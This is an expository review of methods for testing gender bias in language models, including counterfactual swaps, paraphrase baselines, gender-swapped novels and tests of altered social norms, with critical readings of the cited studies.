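A later version of the paper reports results for ten open models from 2023 and 2024. On the templates that invite a pronoun, the models gave women a probability of 55% to 87% in the female-dominated jobs and men a probability of 73% to 94% in the male-dominated ones. The rest went to the other gender or to neutral wording. Chen and colleagues call this substantial bias. However, women held 89.2% of the female-dominated jobs and men 94.4% of the male-dominated ones, so every model was less skewed than the workforce on these templates. When the question asked directly for the gender, four of the ten models exceeded the real share of men.

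Chen and colleagues don't say how an unbiased model should answer, because that depends on whether one wants an even split or no assumption about gender. They can compare the five pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions without making that choice. With the pronoun templates, instruction tuning raised the share of women in female-dominated jobs in all five models, for example from 55% to 86% in Llama 3 8B. In male-dominated jobs, the share of men rose in two models and fell in three.

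### Faulty items

Flawed test sentences make a benchmark's scores less reliable. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. It found systematic problems in all four, including poor definitions, mismatches and logical failures, according to the summary in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson et al., 2024).

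Even the examples that Nangia and colleagues chose for their paper have problems. In one pair, people from the Middle East smell of "perfumes" and people from "the Canada" smell of "perfume". A model could score the first sentence higher because the second has a grammatical mistake. Another pair contrasts mentally ill people with White people, so it replaces a disability with a race. Crowdworkers who checked the items accepted about 80% of a sample from CrowS-Pairs and 62% of one from StereoSet. Nangia and colleagues take this as evidence that their own benchmark is more reliable, but the crowdworkers still rejected about a fifth of its sampled pairs.

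*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) cleaned up parts of both benchmarks along the lines Blodgett and colleagues had proposed, and it describes considerable noise in the data. It also notes that CrowS-Pairs separates items that express a stereotype from items that contradict one, although the two kinds often convey the same idea with the roles reversed.

Tests with well-formed sentences can also mislead, because a model may prefer one pronoun for reasons unrelated to a stereotype. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, wrote pairs such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They removed sentences containing any word strongly associated with one gender in the Pile, a large collection of training text. They counted a model as neutral on a pair if it gave neither sentence more than 1.65 times the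 probability of the other.

The 28 models Belem and colleagues tested were neutral on only 9% to 41% of sentence pairs that differed only in the person's gender. On the shortest sentences, Mixtral 8x7B mostly preferred the male version and MPT 30B mostly preferred the female one. Belem and colleagues describe this as a worrying level of gender bias, but the results could also come from a general preference for one pronoun, or from phrases that are associated with a gender even though their individual words aren't.

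A raw pair score can reflect the model's general preference for one pronoun, so it has to be compared with that preference, as in *EuroGEST*. OccuGender partly avoids this problem because a general preference for "he" affects nurses and firefighters alike, so the difference between their scores still reflects the jobs. CrowS-Pairs partly avoids it by not scoring the pronoun itself.

### When a template names the usual group

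Many tests identify a person's group with an adjective, as in "the male nurse" or "the female CEO". Writers tend to mention a characteristic when it is unusual, so "male CEO" is a rare phrase even though most CEOs are men. A model may react to the odd wording as well as to the gender.

Kohankhaki and colleagues found what may be an effect of this kind in tests about race. They trained language models released between 2019 and 2024 to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative. They then filled templates with different racial groups, for example by adding a racial adjective to the neutral statement that a cartoonist is someone who specialises in drawing cartoons. Their measure compares one group with the average of all six:

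gap = error rate for the group − average error rate across the groups

On one of the three sets of templates, most models mistook sentences that mentioned White people for negative ones more often, and for positive ones less often, than they did for the average group. Kohankhaki and colleagues think it unlikely that the models are biased against White people. They suggest that the templates are at fault, because English texts rarely state that someone is White.

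Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't confirm it. Several models made similar errors on sentences about African Americans, whose race writers state more often. Another possible explanation is that texts mentioning race are often about conflict, which would give several racial terms negative associations. We can't infer from either explanation how a model treats a White person whose race isn't stated, which is the usual case. The problem also seems smaller in newer models. Averaged over the three sets of templates, the difference in false negatives between the most and least affected groups was about 21 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 2 points for Llama 3 8B.

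The experiments didn't cover gender, but the same problem could affect the astrophysicist in CrowS-Pairs. Writers are more likely to specify an astrophysicist's gender when she is female, so "astrophysicist" may be easier to predict after "female" than after "male". The model would then score the stereotyped sentence higher even if it didn't associate making discoveries with either gender. Names and pronouns are safer than adjectives because English writers use them for both men and women.

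### Every edit also changes the wording

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) object in *Compared to What?* that even a flawless pair differs in wording as well as gender. Language models often change their answers after harmless rewording, so a different answer after a swap could be a reaction to gender, the new wording or both. There are also several ways to make the swap, such as replacing "male" with "female" or changing only the pronouns, and they may have different effects. In causal inference, such an edit is called a compound treatment because it combines more than one possible cause.

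Their solution is a paraphrase baseline, which plays the role of a placebo. For each text, they proceed as follows:

1. They swap the person's gender and measure what share of the text's tokens has changed.
2. They have GPT-5.2 reword the original text without changing its meaning, aiming for the same share of changed tokens. It gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point.
3. They run the model on all three versions and check whether the swap changes its output more than the rewording does.

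One of the texts is a message from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Her gender appears only in "28F", so the swap changes one of 58 tokens. The matching paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of how intense the ache is.

The length of an edit affects how many answers change. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% on a question about whether patients could manage at home. A gender swap would therefore look harmless if compared with a much larger edit and harmful if compared with a much smaller one.

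They first tried the method on 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, after removing those in which the patient's gender was medically relevant. The table shows the flip rate, which is the share of questions where the model's answer changed:

| Model | Gender swap | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% |

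The change in wording can account for most of the flips in both models. Changing the gender flipped 14.9% of the smaller model's answers, but the paraphrases in the second column flipped nearly as many. The excess of about seven questions could easily be chance, so it is not strong evidence that the model diagnoses women and men differently. The larger model's excess of about 13 questions was statistically significant, though small.

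### Three ways to measure a change

A flip rate counts a change only if it switches the model's answer, so it is zero for Daniel and Danielle in the worked example.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities themselves. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for the two versions and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ × sum of P(k) log₂ [P(k) / M(k)] + ½ × sum of Q(k) log₂ [Q(k) / M(k)]

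where k runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two versions have no possible answer in common. For Daniel (0.80 yes, 0.20 no) and Danielle (0.90 and 0.10), it is 0.014. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, this measure detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

Neither measure shows which gender the model favours. For that, Yang and colleagues use a regression:

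Δ = β × d + error

Δ is the log-odds for the swapped text minus the log-odds for the paraphrased text, and d is +1 if the swap changed a man to a woman and −1 if it changed a woman to a man. The regression coefficient β is the average shift towards an answer when the person becomes a woman. For example, if the question is whether someone is a professor, and swaps to female lower the log-odds by 0.6 on average while an equal number of swaps to male raise them by 0.4, β is −0.5.

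The direction of a change matters because rewording should raise some answers and lower others, mostly at random. Over thousands of texts, these changes largely cancel out, while a consistent effect of gender remains. A gender effect can therefore be detected even if it is much smaller than the changes caused by rewording.

### Older findings that lose their support

Yang and colleagues applied the baseline to MedPerturb, a 2025 dataset of 100 clinical texts by Gourabathina and colleagues. The original study had concluded that gender and writing style influence models more than they influence doctors. Each text comes with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as lab tests. The edits swap or remove the patient's gender, or add hesitant phrases or colourful language.

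Four edits, three questions, five measures and two Llama 3.1 models gave 120 tests. Only 5 showed a significantly larger change than the paraphrases, all for colourful language in the smaller model. None of the 60 tests about gender did. Checking only whether a change exceeded the randomness in the model's own answers would have been too lenient. Fourteen of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model passed that check, but 12 of those 14 did not show a significantly larger change than paraphrasing.

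DiscrimEval, which Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023, covers decisions such as loans and promotions. Yang and colleagues used a version with 70 scenarios that compares a white, 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles, each differing from him in gender, race or age. In Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as a woman raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by 0.33, and describing the person as Black raised them by 1.00. But none of the 14 contrasts changed the output significantly more than a matched paraphrase did, in this model or in the 8B version. The original audit tested Claude 2.0, so the new result doesn't refute it.

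The "0 of 14" result for DiscrimEval is weaker than it sounds, because none of the five measures used there accounts for direction. Yang and colleagues didn't use the regression here because it fits less naturally when every profile is compared with a single reference person. A test of whether the shifts consistently go in one direction could still find an effect.

### Biographies and the professor's log-odds

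A test on Bias in Bios shows that a real effect can remain after the comparison. De-Arteaga and colleagues published this collection of professional biographies, labelled with occupation and gender, in 2019. Yang and colleagues selected 4,472 of the biographies, split equally among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They swapped the gendered words in each one and asked two Qwen3 models whether the person was a professor or a nurse.

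Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.49 in the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.52 in the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with matched paraphrases. Each result is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. The estimates were similar when the baseline was an irrelevant sentence added to the start of the biography, and in a separate set of 1,724 biographies.

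To convert log-odds to odds, one raises e to the power of the shift. Since e^(−0.5) is about 0.61, the swap reduces the odds of "professor" by about 39%. The effect on the probability depends on how sure the model was before:

| Log-odds before | "Professor" before | "Professor" after a swap to female |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 85% |
| 15 | 99.99997% | 99.99995% |

Most biographies are closer to the last row. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, because a biography usually makes clear whether someone teaches at a university or works on a ward. The swap can only change the answer if the log-odds were within about 0.5 of zero. If the log-odds followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 15, only about 1.3% of answers would flip. In the 32B model, the flip rate was 0.7 percentage points higher for the swaps than for the paraphrases.

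A shift of this size hardly matters for sorting clear biographies, but it could matter for a model that has to decide close cases. It is also smaller than the shift one would expect from someone who used gender as a clue. According to the figures behind WinoBias, about 90% of nurses are women. If half of professors are women, learning that a person is a woman and not a man should lower the log-odds of "professor" by

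ln(0.5/0.1) − ln(0.5/0.9) = 2.2

The models shifted by less than a quarter of that. Gender was useless as a clue in this selection of biographies because the groups were the same size, but the models weren't given that information. The result is good evidence that the models associate women with nursing more than with professorships, but not that they exaggerate the difference.

### Why a null result isn't proof

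Even if gender has an effect, a swap may change no more than a paraphrase does for several reasons, such as a small sample. For the 8B model on the medical questions, the reported p-value of 0.272 implies a margin of error of roughly 2.6 percentage points around the excess of 0.8. The data are compatible with no effect of gender, but also with one that changes about 3 diagnoses in 100. MedPerturb has only 100 texts, and the 8B model answered yes to one of its questions 99% of the time, so there was almost nothing to flip.

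The baseline may also be too high. A paraphrase can change the meaning of a clinical text, for example by making a symptom sound more serious. Some of the resulting changes in the model's answers would then be justified, and a gender effect would have to be larger to stand out. Yang and colleagues did check that the method can detect a large effect. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did. But this is only weak evidence that the method can detect small effects.

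Flips can also differ in direction even when their rates are equal. Suppose a paraphrase and a gender swap each change 14% of diagnoses. If the paraphrase makes half of those diagnoses more serious and half less serious, while a swap to female makes most of them less serious, women are worse off. The medical tests didn't measure the direction of the changes.

A model's sensitivity to small changes in wording doesn't excuse its decisions. If a man is sent for a scan and an otherwise identical woman isn't, she still goes without the scan, even if a synonym could have had the same effect. The baseline helps to identify why an answer changed, but the answer may be a problem whatever the reason.

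### Removing gender instead of swapping it

Removing a person's gender from the text, as well as swapping it, can show whether a model favours women or penalises men, because the man and the woman can each be compared with a person of unstated gender. Suppose the log-odds of a loan are 1.0 for a man, 1.6 for a woman and 1.5 when gender is missing. The gap between the man and the woman is 0.6. The man is 0.5 below the person of unstated gender and the woman is only 0.1 above, which suggests that most of the gap is a penalty for men.

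But a model may not treat a text without gender as neutral. If it treats an unspecified nurse as a woman, removing "she" will change little, and the woman's result will look like the unbiased one. Removing gender also takes more rewriting than swapping it, since verbs have to change to fit "they".

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used both methods. They adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions from DiscrimEval in which a yes was always good for the person. Each scenario appeared once with each of the eight combinations of two genders and four races, and once with neither stated. They tested two older models, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1.

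Stating gender and race moved the log-odds of a yes by an average of 1.34 in Qwen and 3.85 in GPT-4.1, ignoring direction. Christian and Mazor then tried instructions meant to bring the answers closer to those the model gave without this information. Every instruction moved them further away:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
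| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but they could reverse a bias in individual scenarios. For one scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67, but it favoured women by 1.95 when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender.

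The distances in the table are not all due to gender and race. The main experiments have no paraphrase baseline, and Yang and colleagues found that rewording had comparably large effects on Llama models in similar scenarios. The instructions also add text, which may make a model more likely to answer yes whoever the person is. A fairer comparison would add the same instruction to the version without gender and race. The researchers always removed gender and race together, so we can't tell from the distances how much gender contributed. The consistent differences between groups, such as Qwen favouring women, are better evidence because the wording was otherwise the same.

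Hiding the person's gender and race from the model worked. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool for sending a question to a copy of itself that hadn't seen the original conversation. When the question sent to the copy left out gender and race, the first model usually adopted the copy's answer. The results were then closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and the significant differences between groups disappeared.

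The models were less reliable at using the tool on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted a copy in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. Gendered pronouns remained in 78% of the questions Qwen sent and 33% of those GPT-4.1 sent. A developer who wants a blind decision would do better to remove the information before the model sees it. Even then, a mention of maternity leave or a women's college could reveal the person's gender.

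## Tests that exchange gender throughout a text

A text-wide swap exchanges all the gendered words in a story, which also reverses many of the rules its characters live by. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Mr Bennet's estate must pass to a male relative, so his wife is desperate to find husbands for their five daughters. After the swap, the estate must pass to a female relative, and Mr Bennet is desperate to find wives for his five sons. A person swap changes one character's gender and leaves the rules in place. If it made Elizabeth a man, the Bennets would have a son to inherit the estate, and much of the plot would disappear.

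Researchers can ask a model the same questions about both versions of a story. If x is the original, τ the swap and f(x) the model's answer, a model that relies only on the story should satisfy

f(τ(x)) = τ(f(x))

For example, if the model answers that Mrs Bennet worries about her daughters' future in the original text, it should answer that Mr Bennet worries about his sons' future in the swapped text. No character states the reversed gender norms, so the model has to infer them from what the characters do.

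### Reversed societies in fiction

Writers reversed gender norms long before language models existed. In Rokeya Sakhawat Hossain's *Sultana's Dream* (1905), a woman from Calcutta visits Ladyland, where women run the country and men live in seclusion. When she asks where the men are, her guide replies, "In their proper places, where they ought to be" (Memorial Art Gallery, 2023). The visitor doesn't understand, although her own society applies the same rule to women. According to Lehigh University's *Sultana's Dream* exhibit, the rule began when the head of a women's university asked all men to go into seclusion before she defeated an invading army.

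Charlotte Perkins Gilman's *Herland* (1915) removes men altogether, so readers can see which tasks supposedly needed them. Gerd Brantenberg's *Egalia's Daughters* (1977) is closer to a text-wide swap. Women, called "wim", hold power, while men look after the home and are called "menwim", a word derived from the word for women. In a review, Vahamaki calls this technique "lexical gender reversal". The publisher, Hachette Book Group, says the novel raises the question of whether gender or power is to blame for subjugation.

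People who retell a story with a character's gender changed tend to change other things too. In *When the Hero Becomes a Girl*, Chen and Yan (2025) compared 415 fan stories that turn a male character such as Harry Potter into a woman with 400 that don't. The words most typical of the female versions included "giggle", "cuddle", "dress" and "skirt". If a model judged the female Harry differently, these details could be the reason, rather than her gender. Changing only the gendered words in a text avoids this problem.

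### Swapping a whole novel

Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, describes a program for making such swaps and applies it to *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Great Gatsby*. It works as follows:

1. The program splits the novel into words, spaces and punctuation marks. It replaces only whole words, so "manor" doesn't become "womanor".
2. It looks up each word in a list of more than 930 replacements, which includes plurals and possessives. It changes each word at most once, so a man who has become a woman doesn't turn back into a man.
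3. For "her", which can become "him" or "his", and "his", which can become "her" or "hers", a language model chooses the grammatical option. The model returns only the pronouns, and the program checks them and inserts them.
4. The program replaces the characters' names with names that Draelos chose by hand.

Some replacements work in only one direction. "Mayoress" becomes "mayor", but "mayor" does not change, because modern readers would find a female mayor less odd than a "mayoress". Draelos tried keeping the characters' names, replacing them with unrelated ones, and exchanging the names of famous pairs such as Elizabeth and Darcy, but all three made the novels hard to follow. Draelos therefore gave most characters similar-sounding names, such as David for Daisy. Elizabeth became Theodore, which has a similar range of nicknames.

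The program changes only the words on its list, so Draelos concludes that it can't wrongly change a genderless word. This holds only if every word on the list is gendered wherever it appears. The list exchanges "beautiful" and "handsome", so a handsome house would presumably become a beautiful one. The program changes "Count" to "Countess" only when the word is capitalized, but it would still change a sentence that begins "Count the apples".

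Draelos read the whole of the swapped *Gatsby*. The program had flagged 4 pronoun errors, and Draelos edited about 38 sentences by hand. Draelos reports an error rate of 1.0%, but this divides the total of 42 by the novel's 4,152 gendered words. As a share of its 3,407 sentences, the rate is

42 / 3,407 = 1.2%

At that rate, if errors occur independently, about 22% of 20-sentence passages would contain at least one error before correction. Draelos edited about 15 of the 7,104 sentences in *Pride and Prejudice*, or 0.2%, but read only excerpts. If the whole novel needed edits as often as *Gatsby* did, about 88 sentences would need editing.

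Some of the edits were matters of taste, but others fixed serious errors. For example, the program had written that David "put his arm through her abruptly", where "her" should have been "hers". For comparison, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports errors in 22 of 500 sentences (4.4%) produced by a simpler word-list swap. Most involved pronouns that no longer matched a name, such as "she" for a male baseball player. Draelos's new names prevent many errors of this kind. The two rates also come from different kinds of text.

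### What one missed swap can show

Draelos also gave the task to chatbots, and in July 2026 asked ChatGPT to swap only the gendered words in the beginning of *Gatsby*. In one sentence, the narrator mentions a dog that ran away and a Finnish woman who made his bed and cooked breakfast. ChatGPT changed the dog's gender but not the woman's. Draelos suggests that the model struggled to imagine a man cooking breakfast.

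The anecdote shows that a chatbot can miss an obvious swap, but not that a stereotype caused the error. Researchers therefore need to check swaps made by chatbots. In *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?*, Chance, Yin and colleagues (2023) found that the older GPT-3.5 often failed to change "father" to "mother", a swap that involves no unusual role. A stereotype more easily explains another change GPT-3.5 made, in which a female character didn't go to war as the male original had.

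A proper test would repeat the sentence many times with a man or a woman who either cooks breakfast or chops wood. If stereotypes cause the errors, the model should fail to swap the cook's gender more often when the cook is a woman, and the woodcutter's gender more often when the woodcutter is a man. Random omissions would not follow this pattern.

Missed swaps also matter outside literature. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which tests models' medical recommendations, uses a language model to swap gender throughout a patient's case and copy everything else word for word. If that model misses one pronoun, the patient's gender becomes inconsistent, and the inconsistency may change the advice.

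### Which norms does the swap reverse?

Draelos's list includes clothes and exchanges "petticoat" with "trousers", so a woman in a petticoat becomes a man in trousers. The swapped novels therefore reverse the norms of inheritance and courtship but keep the real norms about clothing.

This follows from how a swap works. A text that reflects the usual clothing norm pairs people with garments like this:

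(woman, petticoat), (man, trousers)

Exchanging only the people reverses the norm:

(man, petticoat), (woman, trousers)

Exchanging the garments as well restores the original pairs. "Mother" and "niece" are gendered by definition, but "petticoat" is associated with women because of a norm about who wore petticoats. The more words like "petticoat" the exchange list includes, the more of the original norms survive.

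A sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* shows the choice. Elizabeth has walked across muddy fields to visit her sick sister, and Bingley's sisters make fun of her appearance:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | I hope you saw her petticoat, six inches deep in mud. |
| People and garments exchanged | I hope you saw his trousers, six inches deep in mud. |
| Only people exchanged | I hope you saw his petticoat, six inches deep in mud. |

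In both swapped versions, a man receives the mockery that the original directs at a woman. A researcher should use the trousers version to test whether a model judges a muddy man as harshly as a muddy woman, because a man in a petticoat might attract comment even if he were clean. A researcher studying clothing norms needs the petticoat version. Its speaker objects only to the mud, which suggests that petticoats are normal for men in the text's society. A model that calls the petticoat itself scandalous has applied our society's norms instead.

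Brantenberg also has the men of Egalia wear blouses, skirts and dresses and take their wives' surnames, according to The Modern Novel's *Gerd Brantenberg* page. Draelos's manual edits instead preserve gender norms. In *Gatsby*, a man has dried shaving lather on his cheek, and Draelos moved it to the ankle of the woman who replaces him. This fits the modern norm that women shave their legs, although Draelos notes that few did in the 1920s.

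Pregnancy has no male counterpart, so Draelos left it in place, and David gives birth to a boy in the swapped *Gatsby*. If a model rejects this passage, the reason may be biology, so the rejection isn't evidence of a gendered norm. Researchers would do better to leave such passages out of tests of norms.

### Separating gender from names and from other characters

Swapping the genders in a novel also changes the names, and a model may have memorized the original. If a model outputs that the swapped Mr Bennet has five daughters, it may be reproducing Jane Austen's version rather than applying a norm. Researchers need a control that changes the names but not the genders.

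*Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can tell which character a pronoun refers to, and it includes a control that swaps names without changing gender. Its short passages come from 1,575 works of fiction, and each passage has two men and two women. In one passage, Tom is disgusted because Julia prefers to talk to Herbert. The control version exchanges Tom's name with Herbert's and Julia's with Maria's, so the characters' genders stay the same. Two other versions exchange gender throughout. In one of them, Maria is disgusted because Herbert prefers to talk to Julia. People checked that the swapped passages made sense and that the pronoun still referred to the same role. After this check and balancing, 1,002 sets of four versions remained.

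The measure is

ΔI = I(across genders) − I(within genders)

where each I is the share of pairs in which the model is right about one version and wrong about the other. All four models tested, which were versions of BERT and SpanBERT from 2018 and 2019, were significantly less consistent across genders than within them. Accuracy alone could hide this. BERT-large was right about 72.6% of masculine passages and 72.1% of feminine ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance, because errors in opposite directions had cancelled out.

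A text-wide swap also changes the gender of several people at once, so it can't show whose gender affected the answer. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by varying two people's genders separately in 11,270 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o rewrote each post in all four combinations of a male or female narrator and a male or female other person. Four models then decided whether the narrator was at fault.

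For GPT-5 mini, making the narrator a woman multiplied the odds of blame by about 0.65, while making the other person a woman multiplied them by 9.2. The two effects were nearly independent, so multiplying them gives the effect of changing both people:

- From two men to two women: 0.65 × 9.2 ≈ 6
- From a male narrator and a woman to a female narrator and a man: 0.65 / 9.2 ≈ 0.07

Exchanging everyone's gender therefore makes blame much more likely in one kind of conflict and much less likely in another. These effects could largely cancel out in a collection that contained both kinds. The strong effect of the second person's gender is also consistent with the larger gap that Si and colleagues found between partners.

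Changing one person's gender altered 10.7% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts, fewer than these odds might suggest, because most posts weren't close calls. Of the altered verdicts, 73% favoured women, too many to attribute to rewording. In a check of 50 rewritten posts, GPT-4o had expressed the narrator's intended gender in 92% and the other person's in all of them. The failures may have slightly weakened the measured effect of the narrator's gender, but they are unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two effects.

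### Swapped fairy tales

Chance and colleagues tested whether swapping gender affects how well a model understands a story. They trained two older models, T5 and BART, to answer questions about fairy tales, then swapped gender in the stories, questions and correct answers of a 1,007-question test set. They made the swaps with a fixed word list, with a list that GPT-3.5 extended one word at a time, and by having GPT-3.5 rewrite the text. They scored the models' answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order.

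| Test set | T5 | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.3 | 59.1 |
| Fixed word list | 64.4 | 59.7 |
| List extended by GPT-3.5 | 62.7 | 59.3 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |

Chance and colleagues interpret T5's lower scores as a sign that it had learned gender stereotypes. But BART scored slightly higher on two of the swapped sets than on the original. T5's drop was also smallest with the fixed list, which left the least room for unintended changes, and largest with the extended list, which had damaged some of the text. For instance, the software split "didn't", and GPT-3.5 treated "didn" as a gendered word and supplied "dida" as its counterpart.

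The researchers also kept the characters' names, so Cinderella becomes "he" in the swapped text. They did this partly because the tales come from many cultures and they didn't want to guess which names were male. T5 may have had trouble with the reversed roles, the mismatched names or the damaged sentences, and the test has no control to separate these causes. The test is weak evidence that stereotypes affected T5's understanding, and it gives little reason to think they affected BART's.

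In a smaller experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote new tales inspired by 30 original passages and their swapped versions. One annotator scored the tales out of 6, deducting points for stereotypes, contradictions and other faults. The 30 tales based on the originals averaged 4.93, and the 30 based on the swapped versions averaged 5.67. Stereotypes accounted for only 5 of the points lost in the first group and none in the second. Most of the gap came from contradictions and poor continuity, which have no obvious connection to gender. The difference needs confirmation because the experiment used only one annotator and few tales.

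### Hidden words in science fiction

Some novels already contain reversed norms, so researchers can test a model on them without swapping anything. Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026), in *Crossing the Gender Binary*, compared 336 works of science fiction with 700 general novels, mostly from the same period. They hid the words "man", "woman" and "person" (and their plurals) one at a time and had a model guess what was missing. The model was RoBERTa, which dates from 2019 and is much less capable than current chatbots. Another model sorted its five likeliest guesses by gender, with these results:

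| Hidden word | Guess | General novels | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | masculine | 41.7% | 39.8% |
| man | feminine | 8.2% | 9.5% |
| man | neutral | 27.7% | 30.1% |
| woman | feminine | 34.3% | 34.4% |
| woman | masculine | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| woman | neutral | 24.2% | 26.9% |
| person | neutral | 52.4% | 57.4% |

RoBERTa replaced "woman" with a masculine word about twice as often as it replaced "man" with a feminine one. Liu and colleagues connect this with the idea that English treats men as the default human beings. Individual sentences are consistent with that idea, since the model often predicted "man" for women who were doctors, teachers or public speakers. But it also predicted masculine words about twice as often as feminine ones when the hidden word was "person" (14.9% against 7.5% in general novels). Much of the asymmetry could therefore come from a general tendency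 to predict masculine words, whatever the woman in the sentence is doing.

Comparing the two genres largely avoids that problem, because the same model guessed the words in both. Its guesses for "man" were feminine slightly more often in science fiction, and its guesses for all three words were neutral more often, but its guesses for "woman" were masculine about as often in both genres. The differences are small, and reversed gender roles may not have caused them, because the genres also differ in subject matter and style.

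Individual sentences show more clearly what the model predicts. The narrator of Joanna Russ's *The Female Man* asks whether it counts "if you love men's bodies but hate men's minds". When the first "men" was hidden, RoBERTa gave "women" a slightly higher probability (0.52) than "men" (0.47). When the second was hidden, it gave "men" a probability of 0.77. This fits an association between women and desirable bodies, although the word "but" may also have led the model to predict a contrast between women and men.

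In *The Word for World Is Forest*, Ursula Le Guin writes that women ran the cities and towns of a forested planet. When Liu and colleagues hid the word "women" from RoBERTa, the model gave "men" a probability of 0.747. They interpret this as a return to the historical pattern in its training text. However, the same sentence mentions that almost every town had a "Men's Lodge", which may have made "men" more likely. Replacing "Men's Lodge" with "lodge" would show how much the phrase affected the prediction.

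The test also gave RoBERTa only this sentence, without the rest of Le Guin's description of the society. Its prediction is evidence that the model associates governing with men by default. The test doesn't show whether a model would still do so if the input first included the society's rules, under which women govern.

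## Tests that describe a society with different norms

An altered-norm test consists of a description of a society whose gendered norms differ from ours and a question whose answer follows from that description. The description states the norms explicitly, so the model doesn't have to infer them, as it would from the single Le Guin sentence or from swapped novels such as those by Draelos.

A description could read like this:

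> In Norland, people expect men to wear skirts and women to wear trousers, and they look down on anyone who doesn't. They expect the woman to propose marriage, and they consider a man pushy if he proposes.

The researcher can then ask questions that need one or more steps of reasoning:

- Daniel and Danielle both arrive at a Norland wedding in skirts. Which of them do the guests stare at? (Danielle.)
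- Ingrid and Tom have been together for six years and both want to marry. Whose friends keep asking, "What are you waiting for?" (Ingrid's.)

The description mentions disapproval so that a model can't answer the first question just from how rare each garment is.

Stories allow a finer measure than right and wrong answers. Suppose that in ordinary wedding scenes, a model has someone stare at a man in a skirt 40% of the time and at a woman in a skirt 2% of the time, a gap of 38 points. If Norland is equally strict, the gap there should be −38. If the model has guests stare at Daniel in 10% of Norland scenes and at Danielle in 25%, the gap is −15, and the model has made this much of the full change:

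(38 − (−15)) / (38 − (−38)) = 53 / 76 ≈ 70%

A model that ignored the rule would score 0%.

As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to reverse gender norms about jobs, clothing, household roles and marriage together. The closest tests either contradict a stereotype about one person or occupation, or change facts or norms unrelated to gender.

### One person who doesn't fit

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested whether a model uses a plain statement about one person, which should be the easiest kind of information to use. They trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch on 508 books and gave it 5,148 short sentences such as "She is a plumber". They then trained a classifier to separate male from female words by the model's internal vectors, and checked which side the vector for "plumber" fell on. If the model had combined the job with the pronoun,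 the vector should have been on the female side.

The classifier's answer matched the person's gender in 82.5% of the sentences that fitted a stereotype and in 43.7% of those that contradicted one. Dutch job titles can have a feminine ending, and for women this made a large difference:

| Person in the sentence | Job fits the stereotype | Job contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 93% | 40% |
| Woman, job title with a feminine ending | 97% | 83% |
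| Woman, job title without one | 60% | 9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a result of 9% means that the vector for "plumber" was nearly always on the male side, even when the plumber was a woman. The model could still continue the sentence with "she", because it also has a vector for the pronoun. Klein and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the internal vectors. Their model was also trained on only about 26 million words, which is very little by current standards.

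More capable models seem to handle such cues better. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) examines how four models combine first names with jobs. In three of them, names strongly associated with one gender mostly kept that gender regardless of the job. Jobs had more influence when the name was ambiguous.

A cue can also describe what the person does. In *Pre-training and Diagnosing Knowledge Base Completion Models*, Kocijan, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2024) tested programs that learn from three-part facts such as "Mary – repairs – cars" and rank possible endings for incomplete ones. These programs aren't language models, but the test has a useful structure. The programs ranked 50 occupations as endings for "Mary – is", first with no information about Mary and then after further training on a fact about her work. This table gives the average rank of the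 correct occupation for one version of each program, averaged over the two genders. Lower is better, and random guessing would give 25.5.

| Program | No fact, job fits stereotype | No fact, job contradicts it | With fact, job fits | With fact, job contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuckER | 21.8 | 29.6 | 19.4 | 25.6 |
| ConvE | 21.4 | 30.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 |
| 5★E | 21.9 | 29.2 | 15.0 | 20.3 |

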